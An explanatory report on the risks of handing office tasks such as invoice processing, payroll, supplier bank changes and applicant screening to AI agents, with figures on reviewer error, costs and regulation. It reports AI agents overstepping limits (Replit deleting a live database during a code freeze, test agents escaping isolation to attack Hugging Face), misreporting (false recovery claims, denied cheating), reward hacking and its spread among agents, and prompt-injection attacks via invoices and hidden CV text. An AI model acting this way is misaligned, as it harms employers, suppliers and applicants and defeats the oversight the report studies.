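The 1% error rate in this example depends on having a very good clerk review the invoices. Suppose the agent gets 40 of 1,000 invoices wrong. Its warning signs flag 300 for review, including 32 of the wrong ones, and the other eight wrong invoices go through unreviewed. If the clerk catches 30 of the 32, ten errors remain, which is 1%.

People tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task much like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. So as an agent improves, its remaining errors become harder for a reviewer to catch, since a clerk who has approved 200 correct drafts in a row has little reason to look closely at the next one.

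A plausible suggestion from an AI system can reduce reviewers' accuracy more than boredom does. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI system and were mostly right. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment closest to office work is Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), in which 181 recruiters assessed job applications with AI advice. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one because they put in less effort.

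Checking an invoice is in some ways easier than reading a mammogram, because the clerk can compare the numbers with the order, but experts still disagree about accounting answers. To check their automated grader, Benchek and colleagues had three experts decide whether models' answers met 1,687 criteria, each a yes-or-no question about one fact or judgement. All three agreed on 89.2% of the criteria, even though they had the criteria in writing and knew that the answers might be wrong.

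Worse reviewing changes the invoice sum a good deal:

| Share of the 32 wrong drafts that the clerk misses | Residual error rate | Automation is cheaper if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (two drafts) | 1.0% | $1,260 |
| 30% | 1.8% | $500 |
| 50% | 2.4% | $332 |

More careful reviewing may be worth paying for. If the clerk spent twice as long on each draft, at $8 instead of $4, and the share of errors missed fell from 30% back to 6%, the break-even loss would rise from $500 to $1,020. Reviewing more drafts is less useful. If the clerk checked all 1,000 and still missed 30% of the wrong ones, the break-even loss would stay at $500. The clerk might well miss even more, because only 4% of all the drafts are wrong, compared with 11% of the 300 with warning signs. Good warning signs save the clerk time and keep errors common enough among the reviewed drafts that the clerk continues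 to expect them.

They also require less accuracy from reviewers. In the clinical trial, Sonnet 5's policy would still have met the target if reviewers had got only 68% of their cases right, whereas GPT-5.4's would have needed 81%.

Using a second model as the reviewer would be cheaper, but it has a similar weakness. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted two to three times as many projects by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as human judges did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom with a malformed 3D model, and a judge would notice the flaw only by opening the model file. APEX-Accounting's automated grader does much better, agreeing with experts on 97% of criteria, but it works from an answer key, which doesn't exist for a new invoice. A second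 model can still help before human review. In the Remote Labor Index tests, a critic agent that sent work back for revision improved the results.

A company can measure how often its own reviewers miss errors instead of assuming a figure. Each month it could add 20 drafts with known errors to the clerk's queue, block payment on them, and count how many the clerk catches. If the clerk catches 14, the company should use a miss rate of 30% in its calculation.

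## What happens when an automated process goes wrong

A clerk who misses six of 20 planted errors will miss some real ones too, and views also differ on how much harm those do. The case for using many more agents now assumes that errors in internal work do little harm because a colleague soon corrects them. That is doubtful for errors that look like finished work.

Most reported errors seem to be minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described on sites such as GitHub. A language model classified 40.7% as causing no real damage, 38.1% as causing a loss the user could recover, 17.1% as difficult to recover from and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. But a few severe incidents can cost more than all the others combined. If a recoverable loss cost $10, a difficult recovery $500 and a severe incident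 $50,000, the severe 3.4% would make up about 95% of the total cost.

The real proportions could differ in either direction. Nobody verified the reports, and severe cases are probably overrepresented because few people post about a harmless slip. But the reports also leave out any errors that users never noticed.

### Six kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a wrong value that later steps treat as correct. An agent may find two plausible readings of a blurred invoice, but the accounting system stores only the one it enters, with no record of the uncertainty. If the agent books a $6,000 chair purchase under rent, the furniture budget looks underspent, and a manager who trusts the report may order more furniture.

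An agent can also take a wrong action that its permissions allow. For example, an agent asked to remove duplicate suppliers might delete the record that has the open orders. The software checks whether the agent's account may delete the record, but not whether deleting it makes sense. The harm depends on how much the account can reach. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company can undo decades of financial controls by giving one agent access to email, purchasing, accounting and payments. GAO's rule that one person approves an invoice and another authorises the payment does little good if the same agent does both.

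A false report that the work is done is harder to spot. The model generates the agent's closing message as it does any other text, so it can write "all 12 bank accounts reconciled" even if the connection to one bank timed out. The bank's own records are better evidence, because asking the agent whether it finished may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught five leading models breaking the rules of cybersecurity tests, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

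Confidential information can leak to colleagues when an agent has broader access than the person using it. Suppose an employee asks the HR agent whether her team's budget will change next year. The agent searches every file its account can open, finds a plan to close the team and summarises it for her. Unlike a wrong account code, this mistake can't be corrected, because she has already read the summary. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues gave its agent only the access rights of the person using it. This prevents most such leaks, unless the agent keeps notes from one person's session and uses them in another's.

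Outsiders can cause some errors deliberately. An agent that reads an invoice receives the supplier's text along with the company's own instructions, and the model cannot always tell the two apart. If a document contains an instruction, the agent may follow it, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. For example, a fraudster could try to get the agent to replace a supplier's bank details. If the agent complies and its account can change them, the next payment goes to the fraudster. Such attacks weaken the argument that internal errors cost little, because an accidental error can affect an invoice of any size, while an attacker will choose a large one.

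Finally, an agent's behaviour can change when its supplier updates the model, even if the company changes nothing. Suppose the old model left the order number blank when it couldn't find one, and the company sends every blank to a clerk. The new model more often fills in a likely number. The clerk then gets fewer cases, which looks like an improvement, but more wrong numbers go through. This could happen even if the new model is better overall. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, guessed more often than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, in the test of factual knowledge described earlier.

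### One misread payment term

Suppose the chair supplier prints "2% 10, net 30" at the foot of its invoices, meaning the company can take 2% off if it pays within ten days and otherwise must pay the full amount within 30. The company no longer asks for a second approval when an invoice matches its order, so it could easily pay in time for the discount. But the agent detects only the "net 30" part.

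| Step | What happens | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the fields | The agent enters "30 days" and no discount | Many suppliers give 30 days |
| Matching | The goods, price and quantities agree | The three-way match does not cover payment terms |
| Payment | The company pays $6,000 on day 30 instead of $5,880 by day ten | The supplier gets the full price on time and has no reason to complain |
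| Bookkeeping | The ledger shows an expense of $6,000 | It agrees with the invoice and the bank statement |
| Next order | The agent looks up the supplier's last invoice and finds "30 days" again | The new entry agrees with the old one |

Nine months later, a buyer asks the supplier for a better price and learns that the supplier has been offering 2% off all along. If 40 of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices carry this footer, each for $6,000, the company has lost $120 on each of 360 invoices, or $43,200. That is $4,800 a month, most of the $5,800 the agent saved in the earlier example where errors cost $100 each. The suppliers owe no refund, because the company paid too late to get the discount.

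If the agent had misread 30 days as 60, the supplier would have sent a reminder within weeks. Companies tend to find out about errors that cost an outsider money because the outsider complains. Errors in the outsider's favour, such as a missed discount, an early payment or a duplicate payment, can go unnoticed until someone inside the company checks for them.

### Why these errors differ from a clerk's

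A clerk could misread the same footer, but in a team of ten, the others would probably read some of those invoices correctly, and someone might ask why the same supplier has two different terms. An agent that handles all the invoices can make the same mistake every time, leaving no contradiction for anyone to find.

An agent can do more damage than clerks even if it makes no more errors, because its errors can come all at once. Suppose clerks get 1% of 1,000 monthly invoices wrong and their errors are independent. They will make about ten errors in a typical month, and more than 20 less than once in 500 months. Now suppose an agent makes no errors for nine months, then misreads a new layout that a tenth of the invoices use. Its average over the ten months is also 1%, but all 100 errors come in one month. If each sends $6,000 to the wrong account, the company is short of $600,000 and may struggle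 to pay salaries. The average cost per invoice would not show this difference.

The more transactions an automated process handles, the more errors build up before anyone notices. John Landy, chief technology officer of the billing software company Billtrust, warns in PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026) that a 1% error rate can create 100 problems a day. That implies 10,000 transactions a day. A company with that volume would have 3,000 problems to sort out if nobody checked for a month.

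Some of these errors will surface only at an audit. If an auditor draws 60 invoices at random from the nine months in the example, there is a 91% chance that at least one has the misread discount. But the auditor will find the mistake only by comparing the printed terms with the entry, because the amounts agree.

Errors are easier to fix when they share a cause. Once the buyer knows about the footer, staff can search for every invoice that has it and correct the agent's instructions in an afternoon. If ten clerks had made unrelated mistakes, staff would have no common feature to search for and would have to recheck every invoice.

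That repair requires someone who understands the process. A clerk who had paid the chair supplier for years would probably have remembered the discount, but after a year of automation she may have moved to another job, and new clerks who only approve drafts have less chance to learn such things. At the company that Wornow and colleagues studied, five people and an RPA bot did what had taken 20. If the bot had stopped for a month, those five could have done only about a quarter of the work by hand, even if they still remembered how. The same applies when agents replace staff. Companies have always lost knowledge when staff leave, but usually one person leaves at a time and there are colleagues left to ask.

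It may also be unclear who has to deal with the problem. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers were unsure who should be held responsible when an AI system fails. A supervisor usually handles a clerk's mistake, but an agent's mistake might be the responsibility of the finance department, the IT staff who set its permissions or the supplier that changed the model. Each can reasonably expect one of the others to act.

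### Three incidents

The best-known accident with an agent happened to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he ran a 12-day trial of Replit, whose agent writes and runs software. On the ninth day, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and the agent had a written instruction to show him every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025).

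The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it anyway, so the lasting loss was mostly his time and trust. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated this. But the same model had just been wrong about the recovery, so its account of its motives is weak evidence of what happened.

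Software companies normally build and test on a development copy and keep the live data, called production, out of reach. Replit's agent was working in development but could still delete production data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began to separate development from production automatically, improved its recovery tools, added a mode in which the agent can only plan, and promised Lemkin a refund.

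Separating the databases was a better fix than a stricter instruction would have been. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and told them not to cheat. The strictest wording listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

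A few days after Lemkin's accident, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user, Anurag Gupta. Jack Vanlightly, who writes about software systems, notes that Gupta was only trying the agent out. Neither his trial nor Lemkin's was an established office process, but an agent that tidies a company's shared folders would also need to be able to delete files.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in what should have been an offline environment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement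 five days later. Few companies test hacking skills, so the incident is a poor guide to how often an invoice agent will misbehave, but it shows that internal work can harm outsiders if its isolation fails.

### Agents that take forbidden shortcuts

The ExploitGym agents were trying to get a good score without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. "Cheating" here describes what the agent does and doesn't necessarily imply a motive.

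The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on what it calls ordinary tasks. Among the 20 models it covers, the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios ranges from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An office agent could do something similar in a shared finance folder.

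Switching models can change the cheating rate considerably. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, although the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low cheating rate doesn't mean a model is safe in other ways. The newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models but were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in documents. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

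These tests evaluate agents one at a time, but a large company may have many agents that read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads. Each agent had to write a program to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. Correct code failed the faulty test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the test. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

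Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. The cheating rate was 4% when the record held only honest work, and 94% among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted.

Something similar could happen with the company's rent if the accounting system won't close an invoice without a delivery receipt number, because rent has no delivery. An agent could report the problem or enter a number from another order. If the case history shows that another agent entered an old number last month and the system accepted it, the next agent has both a method that works and what looks like permission to use it. Vaid thinks both may explain the copying.

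Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated as well. So a clerk who rejects a made-up receipt number should probably also remove it from the history that other agents read. Warnings helped more. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and two did after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

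Cheating did not always carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time when given a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. This suggests that a company should start a new session for each invoice instead of having one agent process the whole day's invoices.

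Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

These percentages don't estimate how many invoices an agent would falsify, because the researchers built scenarios with a tempting shortcut. Most invoices offer no such shortcut, since processing them honestly also works. Vaid used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The AI Security Institute's tests are even further from office work, since the models had to break into simulated computer systems. The Decoder reports cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% in those tests, which the institute treats as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

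*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer. It gives 13 models tasks with several steps and tools, where an agent can skip a verification step or infer the answer from nearby data instead of working it out. The lowest cheating rate was zero. Office work also has many verification steps that an agent could skip, such as confirming a new supplier's bank details by a second route. Its measures of success can be crude too. If a company judges its help desk by how fast tickets close, an agent can score well by closing them without solving anything. Vaid's results suggest that cases are most dangerous when the honest answer cannot pass the check, as with the rent. A company can look for such cases before it installs an agent.

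### The comparison with people

People do all of this too. Clerks mistype numbers, mention salaries to the wrong colleague, say they have finished when they haven't, and obey fraudulent emails that seem to come from the boss, and some steal. Vaid expected agents to copy accepted cheats partly because psychologists had found that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so. But an agent has no debts that might tempt it to steal, and its log can record every action, whereas a clerk who embezzles money usually tries to hide it.

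This is a good reply to anyone who rejects an agent only because it makes mistakes, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of risk are equal. Companies have spent centuries developing controls for people. A clerk who steals can lose her job or go to prison, and two clerks who must both approve a payment seldom conspire. Those penalties don't apply to a model, and two copies of the same model checking each other may miss the same errors without colluding.

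A company could compare clerks with an agent by assigning invoices to them at random, with the usual checks on both. After a year, auditors who don't know which group handled an invoice would recheck a sample against the original documents. Counting only reported errors would favour whichever group's mistakes were harder to notice. The company would then compare each group's total loss per 1,000 invoices, its largest monthly loss, and how long each error went unnoticed. The losses should include theft, the cost of correcting errors, and any loss that fell on suppliers or staff.

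Even that would provide little information about rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a severe loss happens in fewer than one invoice in 10,000, a company would need to process about 30,000 invoices without one. At 1,000 a month, that would take two and a half years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Companies would have to pool their records, including the model version involved in each loss. Insurers could do this with their claims data, since they receive claims from many companies and already price insurance against employee theft.

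## Which internal tasks can be automated safely now

Any company can estimate how much harm an error in a particular task would do, without waiting years for insurers to collect enough claims. A task is safe to automate if the company and the people affected could bear both the expected loss and the worst plausible loss from errors that existing checks miss. By that standard, agents can now route IT tickets, reset ordinary passwords and approve small expense claims on their own. They can prepare most other office work for a person to approve. They shouldn't change a supplier's bank details or reject a job applicant.

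### Seven questions about a task

Two rough sums give the losses:

Expected loss = cases × share the agent gets wrong × share of those errors that the checks miss × average loss per error

Worst plausible loss = largest loss in one case × cases that go through before anyone notices

A company seldom knows all these numbers, but seven questions show which of them are likely to be large.

A task is safer to automate when someone can check the result quickly, which is easier if the agent shows its evidence. A reviewer can confirm a contract's start date in seconds if the agent gives the page number. Confirming why travel costs rose in March might take an hour, so a busy reviewer will be tempted to accept any plausible explanation. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey for the software company SAS in which the main reason decision-makers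 gave for overriding an AI system was that it hadn't explained its answer well enough.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of permission for agents. At the middle level, an agent needs approval for an action unless the company can reverse it or otherwise limit the harm. Most actions meet this condition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. But that rate is per action, and one case can involve many actions. If each case took 20 actions and none had more than one irreversible action, 16% of cases would still contain one.

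One test of whether a task is safe to automate is whether the largest possible loss has a limit. An agent that can approve expense claims of up to $200 can lose at most $200 per claim. If it handles 50 claims a day and someone checks its work every five working days, it can lose up to $50,000 between checks, but only if every approval is wrong. Limiting total approvals to $2,000 a day would reduce that maximum to $10,000.

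A company can test an agent on last year's cases and expect similar results this year, unless the task's rules change every quarter or exist only in a manager's head.

Tasks are safer to automate when the agent needs little access. To route a ticket, an agent only has to read it and change one field, so a mistake can't spread far. Other tasks need much more access. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

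If an outsider could gain by feeding the agent false information, the error rate from honest cases can't be used to estimate losses. The expected-loss sum assumes errors happen by accident at some average rate, but a fraudster looks for the kind of case the agent gets wrong and then sends more of them.

Finally, does anyone's livelihood or legal position depend on the result? A company that underpays one of its 500 employees has an error rate of only 0.2%, but that employee bears the whole loss and may be unable to pay her rent.

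A good answer to one of these questions may not make up for a bad answer to another, so the answers don't add up to a score. A change of bank details has simple rules and affects a single field, but it can send a large payment to a thief. If an outsider could gain a lot, the process needs a person or a fixed check that the outsider can't influence. If someone's livelihood is at stake, a person should decide. The other weaknesses are often fixable, for example with a spending limit or narrower access.

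### Eleven common tasks

The table applies these questions to eleven tasks, using the four degrees of delegation from the chair invoice example: reading and reporting, drafting, proposing an action for approval, and acting alone. The ratings are judgements, since no experiment has compared all eleven tasks. They assume that the company has tested the agent on its own cases.

| Task | How far an agent can go now | Main reasons |
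|---|---|---|
| Routing IT tickets | Act alone | The wrong team can send a ticket back within hours |
| Password resets | Act alone on ordinary accounts, after separate software has confirmed the person's identity | A reset is easy to repeat, but an impostor would gain a working login |
| Expense checks | Act alone on small claims that fit the policy, propose refusals | The rules are in writing and each loss has a limit |
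| Invoice matching | Act alone on the match, propose the payment | The order and delivery record make checking cheap, but a payment is hard to recover |
| Posting accounting entries | Act alone on small recurring entries, propose the rest | Staff can reverse an entry, but one that needs judgement can distort the accounts |
| Granting system access | Act alone on the standard access for a job, propose the rest | Staff can withdraw access, but not what someone has already read |
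| Extracting contract terms | Draft, with a page reference for each term | Staff can quickly confirm a term, but may not notice a missing one |
| Drafting commentary on monthly figures | Draft | The figures are easy to check and the explanations are not |
| Running payroll | Propose | Everyone's pay depends on one monthly run |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Read and report | A fraudster could collect the next payment |
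| Screening job applicants | Read and report, without ranking or rejecting anyone | Nobody sees the errors, and the applicants bear the loss |

Several tasks have two ratings because the agent can safely do some of the actions involved on its own, but not others. For example, if the company has a written list of the access every accountant gets, the agent can grant a new accountant everything on it. If she also asks for the salary files, the agent should send the request to whoever is responsible for those files.

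Password resets are safe to automate only if the agent doesn't verify the caller's identity itself. A caller with a convincing story might persuade an agent, just as callers have persuaded human help desks. Separate software should send a code to the employee's registered phone, and the agent should not be able to skip that step or change the phone number. A person should handle resets for administrators, because one stolen administrator login can give access to every other account.

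An agent can make payroll much easier to approve. It might list the 14 employees out of 500 whose pay differs from last month by more than 5%, with the reason for each. The payroll manager then checks those 14 and the total. But the list leaves out anyone who should have had a raise and didn't get it, so the agent should also list every pay change that managers approved that month and show whether it appears on the payslip.

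### Changing a supplier's bank details

An email from the chair supplier's address says the supplier has changed banks and asks for future payments to go to a new account. The agent would only have to update one field. Real suppliers send requests like this, and the update looks no riskier than changing a postal address.

Suppose a company receives 200 genuine requests a year and four false ones. An agent that accepted all of them would be right 98% of the time. If each false request diverted $48,000 in invoice payments, the company would lose $192,000. Paying a clerk $40 an hour to spend 15 minutes phoning the supplier about each request would cost about $2,000 a year.

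Undoing the change doesn't help much either. Staff can restore the old account number in seconds, but they may not know anything is wrong until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. By then the thief has probably moved the money.

Careful staff at large companies have fallen for similar tricks. Between 2013 and 2015, according to US prosecutors, a Lithuanian man named Evaldas Rimasauskas used false invoices to take more than $100 million from two American internet companies, later identified as Google and Facebook. He had registered a company in Latvia with the same name as one of their hardware suppliers and opened bank accounts in that name, so checking that the account holder's name matched the supplier's would probably not have stopped him.

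Employees of those companies made the payments, so having a person handle the change doesn't prevent fraud by itself. Whether an agent or a clerk opened the email, a clerk should phone the supplier on a number the company had before the request arrived, because the fraudster could have supplied any number in the email. A second person should approve the change.

The call would still be necessary with a better model. If a thief has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, the email may have the right address, the right tone and a correct list of unpaid invoices. Only the account number is wrong, and nothing in the message reveals that.

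The agent can still do most of the other work. It can compare the account number on every invoice with the one on file, which a clerk may not bother to do. When the numbers differ, it can pause the payment, find the old phone number and record the result of the call.

### Screening job applicants

An agent could read 400 applications for one job in an hour and recommend 20 people for interview. This is easy to set up, and the shortlist will probably look sensible, but it is hard to tell whether it is any good.

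A company may discover that an agent entered a wrong invoice total because the supplier complains or the accounts don't balance. But if the agent rejects a good applicant, she goes to work elsewhere and the company never learns what it missed. If the person it hires from the shortlist does well, the agent appears to have succeeded, even if 30 rejected applicants would have done better.

A company could test the agent by taking 40 of the 380 rejected applications at random, mixing them with the 20 it recommended, and asking recruiters to judge all 60 without knowing which ones the agent rejected. If the recruiters would interview four of the 40, the agent probably turned away about 38 suitable people. This test takes a day or two of skilled work for each type of job, and it shows only whether the agent agrees with the recruiters, who may be wrong about who will do the job well.

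The agent's mistakes may also fall on the same people each time. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Today's language models work differently, but one could still consistently mark down applicants for something like gaps in employment. Ten recruiters would disagree about such gaps, so an applicant rejected by one might be accepted by another. If many employers use the same model, they may all reject her.

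Applicants also have a reason to trick the agent. One could use white text on a white background to hide an instruction to rank their CV first. This wouldn't work on every agent, but it would give the applicant an unfair advantage where it did.

Human review is a weaker safeguard for ranking job applicants than for invoices. If the agent ranks 400 people, the recruiter will read the top 20 and may never open the rest. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, described earlier, recruiters with a better AI system put in less effort and became less accurate.

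The break-even sum can also give the wrong answer. If there are plenty of good applicants, wrongly rejecting one may cost the company almost nothing, so the sum favours the cheapest method even though the rejected applicant bears nearly all of the loss. For now, an agent should arrange interviews, answer questions about the job and point out missing documents. If it summarises applications, it should do so for every applicant and leave the choice to a recruiter who reads the applications.

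### What the law requires now

In the EU, applicant screening also has the strictest legal rules of the eleven tasks, but many of them do not apply yet. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats several uses in employment as high-risk, and the European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The duties for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

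From that date, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Before using the system on staff, it must tell them and their representatives. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a serious adverse decision against them, according to *Deployer obligations* from RTR, the Austrian communications regulator.

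Adding a human approval step doesn't necessarily avoid these duties. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone doesn't change a system's classification, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Angene (2026) writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

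Besides recruitment, the employment category in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* includes systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that sends printer problems to the printer team is unlikely to fall into this category, but one that gives the hardest tickets to whoever has closed them fastest might.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned most systems that try to recognise employees' emotions at work. Its transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but they have little effect on tasks such as processing invoices or resetting passwords. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* explains that, for employers, these rules mainly concern deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public.

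Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has limited automated screening since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples include online recruiting without any human intervention. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

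An employer can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having someone click "reject" for each applicant an agent ranks low. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's ranking of applicants. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so an employer should check the current wording before relying on an exception.

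US rules on financial controls affect the accounting tasks. Since 1977, publicly traded companies have had to keep controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, their chief executive and finance chief must certify the accounts, and management must assess the controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls.

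None of this forbids an agent from posting entries, but management can't call the company's controls effective if there is a reasonable possibility that they would fail to prevent or catch a material error in the accounts. The company should therefore be able to show which rights the agent had, who approved what, and when anyone changed the model or its instructions. If one agent can create a supplier, enter its invoice and pay it, an auditor is likely to object even if no money has gone missing.

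### Handing over a task in stages

A company can move from a clerk to an agent gradually, starting with a trial in which the agent judges every expense claim but only the clerk's decisions take effect. Suppose they disagree on 50 of a month's 1,000 claims, and a third person checks the receipts and finds that the clerk was right on 30 and the agent on 20. The agent then made at least 30 errors and the clerk at least 20. They may also have misread the same rule in the same way, so someone should check a sample of the 950 claims on which they agreed.

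Next, the agent can propose decisions for the clerk to approve. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a rule under which the company lets the agent take one kind of action alone once reviewers approve about 95% of its proposals without changes, but always requires approval for irreversible actions. The 95% threshold comes from a single article by a practitioner, and nobody has measured whether it is right. It seems reasonable for routing tickets, where a mistake does little harm, but too low for accounting entries.

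A high approval rate can also mean that the clerk has stopped reading the proposals. To detect this, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests inserting proposals with material errors, like the planted invoice drafts above, and blocking them before they take effect. If the clerk approves most of these, the agent is in practice already working without review.

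The agent can then approve claims of up to $50 itself, and later up to $200, with a limit on each day's total. The company could also wait three days before paying, which helps only if staff check the approved claims in that time and cancel any mistakes.

Checking a random sample of the agent's approvals shows whether it still works as expected. If 10% of its approvals are wrong, a weekly sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one error, but if 1% are wrong, the chance is only 26%. Sampling is therefore useful for noticing that a new version of the model misreads hotel bills, but it is likely to miss a rare fraud. A person should still check every large claim, and the agent should go back a stage whenever its supplier replaces the model.

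Teams using agents in 2025 relied on similar safeguards. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent read live systems but not change them, so the agent could only write bug reports for engineers. Others tested each change in an isolated copy before applying it. Some had a second model score the agent's answers, sent the low-scoring ones to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest.

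Some evidence suggests that such controls help. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the accounting and consulting firm EY and the research firm Oxford Economics. Only 6% had ways to monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Among organisations that had seen an agent take a wrong action, 77% of those with these controls said they had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. But only about 100 organisations had these controls, and careful companies may also have chosen easier tasks for their agents.

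### How much autonomy companies allow

The best evidence on how companies limit agents is still the study by Pan and colleagues, which collected data from April to November 2025. In that study, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Teams kept the number of steps low partly because they found it hard to predict how an agent would plan a long task. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the newest models the respondents used are now more than a year old.

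Nobody has repeated the survey, but agents have gained autonomy in programming. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted Claude Code runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical run stayed at about 45 seconds. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity Anthropic studied and finance a few per cent at most, so these figures are weak evidence about invoice processing.

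Company surveys seem to disagree about how much AI agents act without human approval. In EY's survey, 83% used agents for lower-risk internal work, 41% let them make or approve material business decisions, and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. But *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which people verified 69% of agents' decisions, and Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reports that 77% required human approval in IT operations.

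These results are compatible because the surveys measured different things. A company that lets its agent reset passwords alone but requires approval for every payment could report both that its AI can act alone and that it requires human approval. Companies seem to have given agents more freedom to act on their own while still checking most of the important decisions.

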